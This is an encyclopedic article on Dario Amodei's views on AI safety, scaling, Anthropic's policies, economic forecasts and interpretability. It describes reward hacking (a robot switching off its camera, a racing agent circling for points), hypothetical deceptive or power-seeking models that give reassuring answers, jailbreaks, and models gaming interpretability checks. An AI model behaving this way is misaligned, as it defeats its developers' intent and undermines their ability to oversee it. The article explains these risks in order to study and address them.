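# Dario Amodei's views on AI risk, interpretability and the benefits of powerful AI

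## 2014–2023: safety research, scaling and the founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He is known for believing both that AI could do enormous good within a few years and that it could cause a catastrophe if companies build it carelessly.

Amodei trained in physics and biophysics and at first hoped to find treatments for diseases, including some that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His first AI job was in speech recognition at the Chinese technology company Baidu. He then moved to Google Brain, Google's AI research group. After that he joined OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and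 GPT-3. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula, full of adjustable numbers called parameters, that turns an input into an output. Developers start with random parameters. They feed in examples, measure how wrong the outputs are with a score called the loss, work out which way to nudge each parameter to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeat this many times. A language model trains by predicting the next fragment of a text. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward rather than a correct answer to compare with, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers do not write out the resulting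 behavior line by line in either case. Amodei said in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that developers "grow" models more than they build them.

### A cleaning robot and a burning boat

Amodei's first large contribution to safety research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed ways that AI systems could cause accidents, meaning harmful behavior their designers did not intend. Most public discussion of AI safety at the time concerned superintelligent machines. Amodei and his colleagues thought such scenarios could lead to needless speculation, and they used a fictional office-cleaning robot as their running example.

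If the designers reward the robot only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. This is the problem of negative side effects, and it is hard because nobody can list in advance everything in a building that the robot should leave alone. The designers could penalize the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would have a reason to stop people from changing things.

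Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If its designers reward bleach use because heavy use goes along with good cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem that arises when designers know what they want but it is impractical to check for it often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and set aside a stray cellphone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The remaining two problems arise in learning. Safe exploration means letting the robot experiment with mopping without letting it try a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns how the robot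 behaves outside the setting it trained in, since habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments and partial remedies for these problems. Against reward hacking, they suggested a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would set off an alarm if exploited. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere.

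A real case of reward hacking appeared within months. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Amodei and Jack Clark, another future cofounder of Anthropic, described an agent OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The developers had assumed that the score would reflect winning the race, but they had trained the agent only to score points.

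### Learning a reward from comparisons

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which Amodei co-wrote, tested a method of that kind. People can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate or define in an equation, and the method uses this ability.

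A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to assign a reward to each moment of behavior. The agent trains on the predicted reward, its behavior changes, and the new behavior supplies new clips for people to compare. The link between rewards and choices is this formula:

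$$\hat{P}\left[\sigma^{1} \succ \sigma^{2}\right] = \frac{\exp\sum_t\hat{r}\left(o_t^{1}, a_t^{1}\right)}{\exp\sum_t\hat{r}\left(o_t^{1}, a_t^{1}\right) + \exp\sum_t\hat{r}\left(o_t^{2}, a_t^{2}\right)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ². r̂ is the predicted reward for taking action *a* after observing *o*, and the sums total it over each clip. If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50%; if the first clip's total is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts r̂ until the probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to a chance of winning.

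With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and the agent never got past the first level of Qbert with real human feedback.

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A learned reward only approximates what people want, so an agent can exploit it, just as the boat exploited its score. In these experiments, it helped to keep asking people for comparisons as the agent's behavior changed.

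The approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the usual way to turn language models into chatbots. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that it was somewhat opaque, because the only explanation for an answer is that the average rater liked it. Anthropic's alternative, constitutional AI, gives the model a written set of principles, which outsiders can at least read. A copy of the model judges its answers against the principles, and the model is then trained to follow them more closely.

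### What the scaling laws showed

Amodei's other line of work, on scaling, began at Baidu, where as a beginner he asked what would happen if he made the speech network bigger and gave it more data. The results kept improving, he recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* from November 2024. He thought this might be a quirk of speech recognition until he saw the results of OpenAI's first GPT model, which suggested that the pattern held for language too.

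Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the impression into a measurement. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and the paper credits Amodei with guidance throughout the project. Its law for compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training, is:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

L is the model's loss in predicting text, C is the compute used, assuming a well-chosen model size and enough data, and C_c is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

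The regularity of this return matters more than how poor it may look. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the network's depth or width made little difference. A company could therefore predict how a much larger training run would change the loss before paying for it, and without waiting for a new idea.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that differ from one setting to another, and includes a floor below which the loss does not fall. A scaling law also predicts loss rather than ability, so it does not give the loss at which a model can write a working program or plan an experiment. Amodei links the two by guessing that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer, more complex ones, and that larger networks learn more of the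 tail. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this was "pure speculation" and that only inductive inference supports the expectation that progress will continue.

Even so, the result convinced him. He said at the CFR event that his group measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. If so, the models would matter a great deal for the economy and probably for national security. Amodei told Fortune that more compute makes a model better at prediction but does not settle what values it will have. The scaling trend therefore made safety research urgent, since companies could predictably increase capability by spending more but had no similar timetable for solving the safety problems illustrated by the cleaning robot.

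### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He says the company's leaders broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis but disagreed with his group about its implications. His group felt that the leaders were not serious enough about building such a technology well. This account comes from one side and gives little detail, and he told the CFR audience that he would not go into the reasons in depth. Business Today (2026) reported that he was still declining to argue the matter in June 2026, saying that he was "completely at peace" with the two companies going their own ways.

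Amodei gives several reasons for starting another AI company even though the technology is dangerous. Many organizations can build powerful AI, his term for systems that would beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so one group could not prevent it by abstaining. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". A careful company could make the total risk lower than it would have been otherwise, partly through its own models and partly by changing what its competitors do.

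The weight falls on that last comparison, and nobody can observe it directly. There is no second world without Anthropic in it.

### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" to describe how one company changes the others, not a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The process starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, often with no commercial payoff, and publishes what it learns. His standard example is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The practice attracts recruits. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. Anthropic then loses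 its advantage and has to find something new to be good at, which he regards as the purpose of the process.

This mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and a rejected employer has reason to listen. However, the evidence for its strength is mostly Amodei's recollection. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 post on Philipp Dubach's personal site, points out that rivals' safety policies may resemble Anthropic's because large laboratories face similar regulatory pressure, not because they copied one another. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different doubt about the recruiting signal. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to cite the approved reason, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. He still calls the dynamic "cool" and its effects usually good.

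Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic has to be at the front to pull others upward, which gives its competitors a reason to race on capabilities as well as on safety. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." For Mowshowitz, whether the trade is worth making depends on how good the "top" is. If careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe, then spreading those habits is worth some acceleration. But he thinks the problem is much harder than that and Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", in which case the company is spreading insufficient precautions and shortening the time left to find better ones. The two men disagree more about how difficult alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) than about how competition works.

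People also disagree about whether Anthropic had implied that it would stay out of the lead. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Amodei told CFR that, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to start a race. Some people who worked on AI safety understood from such statements and from private conversations that Anthropic would keep up with the frontier without pushing it. They objected in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 with benchmark scores above its rivals'. Their complaint is more about an impression the company allowed to form than about any explicit public promise. The delay of Claude is good evidence that Anthropic would give up money for caution, although ChatGPT set off the race anyway.

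Anthropic's later statements differ on whether safety work requires being at the frontier. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about the company, including its remark that "you can't do safety from second place", its in-house chip team and its deals for $500 billion of compute. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei granted that Anthropic could have handled the remark better, called the chips and compute ordinary business, and listed sacrifices the company had made, among them strict biological safeguards and support for regulation that was unpopular at the time. He also wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier, but a month later he added in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. The footnote is close to Mowshowitz's existing view, and it weakens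 the case for leading. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to stay at the front, and Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei on "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic first put the argument into practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Its structure is based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. A model at AI Safety Level 2 poses risks comparable to those of other technologies. Amodei told CFR that a Level 3 model could take an unskilled person through steps toward a biological weapon that would otherwise require something like a PhD in virology. At that level, Anthropic would have to add protections against misuse and theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development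 and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Amodei says other companies adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI, a research organization, credits such frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the strongest evidence for the "race to the top", although other companies may have been developing their frameworks in parallel. Anthropic mostly complied with its own framework in the first year, but disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

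Anthropic (2026) restructured the policy in version 3.0, released on February 24, to separate what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but promises to follow them where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and Risk Reports on its models. Outside experts review some of these reports. Anthropic notes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

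Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research. The reasoning is coherent, but it is in tension with the race to the top. If Anthropic expected competitors to follow its example, it would have less need to make its own restraint depend on theirs. Calvin's complaints included the loss of the unilateral commitment, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

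On October 6, 2026, Anthropic completed one of its new goals ahead of schedule, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). It also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei, who by then wanted the whole field to slow down, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

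## 2024–2025: forecasts of powerful AI, its benefits and its effect on jobs

By 2024 many people thought Amodei was a pessimist because he talked mostly about AI's risks. That October he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what could go right. He explained that he had concentrated on the risks because market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depended more on what people did. He had also wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist for his own industry. In the essay he assumed that powerful AI would arrive and tried to work out what could happen in the five to ten years after that.

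### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the more common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and weighed down by science fiction. By powerful AI he means a model, probably similar to today's language models, with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
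- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can order materials or direct experiments this way, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
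- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system that excelled at mathematics but could not manage a month of laboratory work would not qualify.

### Limits on returns to intelligence

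In economics, the marginal return on an input, such as labor, is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much and how quickly being smarter helps with a given task.

Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. The outside world can be slow, since cells take days to grow and long human studies take decades. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, meaning small errors grow so quickly that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Human laws, habits and institutions also hold a system back, as do the laws of physics.

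A formula from computer science shows how strong such limits can be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei has invoked Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. Its usual form is:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole project. Suppose a drug project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. AI that thinks 100 times faster makes the project 1.98 times faster. Even a million-fold increase in thinking speed cannot make the project more than twice as fast unless the wait for experiments also gets shorter.

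Amodei expects AI to work around some of these limits too, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He therefore rejects both the idea of a transformation within days and the idea that smarter machines would add very little. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that the same outside limits will weaken this effect.

People who expect faster change can reasonably object to that last step, because nobody knows how many of these bottlenecks a far more capable system could get around. Amodei calls the list a guess and gives no numbers, so it is a good reason to expect a delay, but readers can't tell from it whether the delay would be five years or fifty.

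### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei bases these numbers on biology, where he once worked. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He thinks powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. At ten times the current rate, biologists would make as many major discoveries in five to ten years as they would otherwise make in 50 to 100.

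Amodei bases the tenfold increase on the claim that these discoveries depend heavily on ingenuity. The same few researchers often make several of them. Scientists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so millions of AIs could pursue them in parallel. He imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or robots to run them. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

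If he is right, the results would include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He supports the lifespan figure by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. This is weak support because much of that gain came from preventing the deaths of children, and slowing aging is, as he acknowledges, a different problem.

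The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. Biologists now know which neglected idea deserved attention in 1990, but a brilliant biologist at the time would have had to test many others that looked just as promising.

The larger doubt is about how long it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the effect was large. However, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and warns that a large increase in AI-designed drugs would overload it. Seven or eight years is most of the decade in his forecast. The forecast is more plausible for discoveries than for medicines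 that patients can get, unless the new drugs work extremely well or governments change the process.

### Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year

In 2024 Amodei described 20% growth in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half of it coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled this claim more broadly, saying he had suggested that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period.

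Amodei wrote that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's then-current income per person, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years. Income per person in the region was around $2,000 when he wrote. At 20% growth a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the end of his range fits that growth rate.

Amodei cites East Asia in the late 20th century as the precedent for 10% growth. Those countries were catching up and could adopt machines and methods that already existed elsewhere. Rich countries would need new technology to grow that fast, and the parts of the economy that AI cannot speed up would increasingly limit overall growth, as in Amdahl's law. Amodei is less confident about growth than about biology for similar reasons, and mentions corruption and weak institutions as further obstacles. In January 2026 he wrote that AI's visible contribution to American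 growth so far had come from datacenter spending in anticipation of productivity gains that had mostly yet to appear.

### The forecasts against the evidence of late 2026

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 he told CFR, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that it would take two or three years, maybe four. In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away, and in June he called it likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. His earliest date has moved from 2026 to 2027. The CFR forecast, which covers March 2027 to March 2029, is a better test of his predictions because a date offered only as the earliest possible one is hard to get wrong.

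In mathematics, AI already meets his definition of powerful AI. In January 2026 he said only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By early December, the LessWrong writer djbinder had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

Progress on long tasks has also been fast. In January 2026, Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. In November, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. That is more than three working days, which fits the "days" in his definition. But METR counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and an employer would expect a smart employee to succeed more often.

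His forecast about programming had the shortest deadlines. At the CFR event he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025), and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve (by March 2026). In June 2026 he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is less than essentially all and covers only the companies most eager to use it. He was right that AI would write more code, and right about some engineers, including ones at Anthropic, but too early about programming in general. He also distinguishes writing code from a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing systems and deciding what to build.

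The evidence is thinnest for physical and scientific work. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei treats the acceleration of medicine as still to come, and he wrote that nobody knows exactly how it will happen. One would expect this unevenness from his own framework. Mathematics requires no cells, patients or permits, and a computer can check a proof, so few things other than intelligence limit progress there. As of December 2026, AI meets parts of his definition impressively, but not all of it.

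### The warning about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow at 10% while a fifth of people were out of work.

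Amodei explained his reasoning most fully in January 2026, starting with the history of farming. Better plows made farmers more productive. Then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole parts of the job, which made the remaining human work more valuable. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now. The displaced workers found jobs in factories and later in offices.

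In the middle stage, the number of jobs depends on how much demand grows. If customers buy ten times as much of the cheaper product, a business with 90% automation needs as many workers as before. If they buy only three times as much, it needs 30% as many. Once machines do all the work, higher demand no longer preserves jobs. The optimistic case relies on Jevons' paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Cheaper legal advice, for example, might bring in so many new clients that the number of lawyers rises.

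Amodei made this 90/10 argument in 2024 and again in May 2026, at an event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Both times, he expected it to hold only for a while. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei was changing his story in 2026, either because of new evidence or because pessimism had become politically damaging, but the main changes are in how long Amodei thinks the comfortable stage will last and how much he emphasizes it.

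He gives four reasons to think that AI will be harder to adjust to than farm machinery:

- **Speed.** AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers in about two years. People need longer than that to retrain.
- **Cognitive breadth.** A graduate who cannot find work in finance can usually try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities. AI may disrupt all three at once, and may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
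- **Advance up the ability ladder.** Anthropic's models progressed from mediocre to very strong programmers. If the same happens across office work, AI will first displace people with lower intellectual ability in every field, and ability is harder to change than a profession. Amodei fears that they could become an underclass with very low wages or no work.
- **Filling the gaps.** New machines usually leave some tasks for people. AI companies look for such weaknesses, collect examples and train the next model on them. Image models once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers fixed this quickly.

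Amodei's case depends heavily on the last reason, because under the 90/10 argument workers are protected for as long as the 10% survives. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is more cautious about that reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged". Amodei replies in effect that these abilities are improving everywhere, so their unevenness may not matter in the end.

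### Three objections and his replies

Some economists expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, however capable it is. Amodei agrees that some will take years, and says this is why he gave a range of one to five years for the job losses when he expected the technology itself sooner. He adds that startups can help old companies adopt AI, or replace them. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that slow adoption would take only a few years rather than fifteen.

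Others accuse Amodei of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He agrees that the amount isn't fixed, but argues that new work helped people in the past because they did it better than machines. If AI is a general substitute for human thinking, it can take the new jobs too. He doubts that physical jobs would remain safe for long, since AI could speed up the development of robots.

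The subtlest objection rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 1,000 contracts or conduct 100 interviews, while a person can do one of either. The AI system gives up ten contracts for each interview it conducts, while the person gives up only one, so the person should do interviews. Amodei replies that the wage might be tiny. In this example, the AI system could do the person's hour of work in a hundredth of an hour. If the AI system rents for $10 an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour, and arranging the trade may cost more than that.

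In the same example, if computing power were so scarce that the AI system's time cost $5,000 an hour, the person could earn up to $50. Comparative advantage fails to protect wages only when AI is both far more productive and cheap. Amodei's reply assumes both conditions, which he expects in the long run.

### What the labor market shows so far

The forecast period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, well below 10%. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate, though he did find weaker hiring of young people in those jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

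*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also found that new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors. A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of a bank does not count as unemployed, so the national unemployment rate can stay low while graduates' careers get worse.

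In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, released the report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, not to layoffs.

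This resembles the early stage of what Amodei described, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible explanations. The decline is also measured from a time when, by Amodei's account, AI could barely write a line of code, so AI can hardly explain the first part of it. The entry-level share of job postings is better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, it was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

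The effect is still small compared with what the warning described. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that is less than 1% of the American labor force. Anthropic published three scenarios for the job market in September 2026, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes possible losses of up to a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. Losses on that scale would be a severe shock, and current data don't rule them out.

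### Remedies

Amodei wants governments to begin by collecting better and faster data on how AI affects employment, as Anthropic does with its index of how people use Claude. He also thinks AI companies can steer customers toward doing more with the same staff instead of doing the same work with fewer people, although he expects the market to produce both.

Amodei's June 2026 proposals include several ways to slow job losses. Under wage insurance, someone who loses an $80,000 job and takes one at $55,000 would receive the $25,000 difference, which makes it easier to start again in a new field. Employers could get tax incentives to keep their workers, and governments could pay for training and help match people to vacancies. Dimon, who also supports this kind of help, said that American aid for workers who lost jobs after the NAFTA trade agreement did not work because the benefits were too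 hard to get.

All of these measures depend on workers having other jobs to move to. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would use the revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Amodei puts more weight on the possibility that demand for labor falls permanently. He thinks many people will need long-term income support if that happens. This could be a universal basic income or capital accounts for everyone.

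Paying for this would take far more money than his first suggestion would raise, a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models. Amodei has described a transformed economy in which AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses built on them earn about $3 trillion a year between them. Three percent of that is $90 billion a year, or around $5,300 for each of the 17 million Americans who would be out of work at 10% unemployment. That is far less than the trillions of dollars Axios wrote that the tax could eventually raise. By June 2026 he was suggesting broader taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and counting on rapid growth to supply the tax base. If AI displaced many workers without bringing that growth, the money would be much harder to find.

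## 2025–2026: the risk of losing control and the case for seeing inside models

The job losses Amodei forecasts could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. He also worries that systems might do things their users don't want, and that no one might notice in time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he argued that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that developers must learn to see inside their models before those models become overwhelmingly powerful.

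### Why testing behavior is not enough

Developers grow models instead of programming their behavior, so they end up with billions of numbers that they can't easily interpret. If a model summarizes a financial document, developers can't say precisely why it used one word instead of another.

Training could therefore produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers can question the model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares questioning the model to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be of some use but is unreliable.

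The same opacity makes it hard to show that the danger is real. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly realistic conditions. He sympathized both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely way to find a "smoking gun".

Amodei also had more ordinary reasons for wanting to see inside models. Developers find jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could see what knowledge a model contains and what leads it to reveal that knowledge, they might block all jailbreaks systematically. Lenders must by law be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't make those decisions with a model that nobody can explain.

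### From neurons to circuits

Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's cofounders, was one of the first to try to work out systematically what every part of a neural network does. He began with networks that recognize images. Each neuron combines numbers from other neurons and passes on a number of its own. Some neurons turned out to have a clear meaning. One detected cars by responding when wheel detectors were active below the body of a car.

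Language models were harder to interpret. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers found that a few neurons in these models had clear meanings, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

A toy network with two neurons can store three concepts this way. Suppose Texas corresponds to the pattern (1, 0), jazz to (−0.5, 0.87) and apologies to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three, so nobody could tell what it means by watching it alone. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once. If all three appear with equal strength, the patterns add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

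Researchers untangle these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a short list of ingredients:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of neuron outputs at one point in the model, each **d** is a pattern like the ones above, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. Training pushes the sum toward **x** while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. In the toy network, the activity (−1, 1.74) would be represented as jazz with a strength of 2 and nothing else. Researchers call these patterns features. Features in real models can be subtle, such as "genres of music that express discontent".

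Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to help label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of the total.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of Claude, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

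Features combine into circuits, which show the steps of a computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature. A circuit for "located within" then activates a Texas feature, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. The model doesn't have to write "Texas", so its answer alone doesn't show whether it worked through the state or memorized the whole question. Researchers can test the circuit by replacing the Texas feature with one for another state, which should change the capital the model gives. By April 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

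A list of concepts does not by itself make a model safer, so Anthropic tested whether these tools could help find a fault. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability. This is encouraging, but the teams knew the model had a flaw, while a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is one to find.

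Amodei wants to use interpretability methods the way a doctor uses an MRI scan, before and after treatment. He warns against training a model directly on the results, because the model may learn to produce good results without its underlying problems being fixed.

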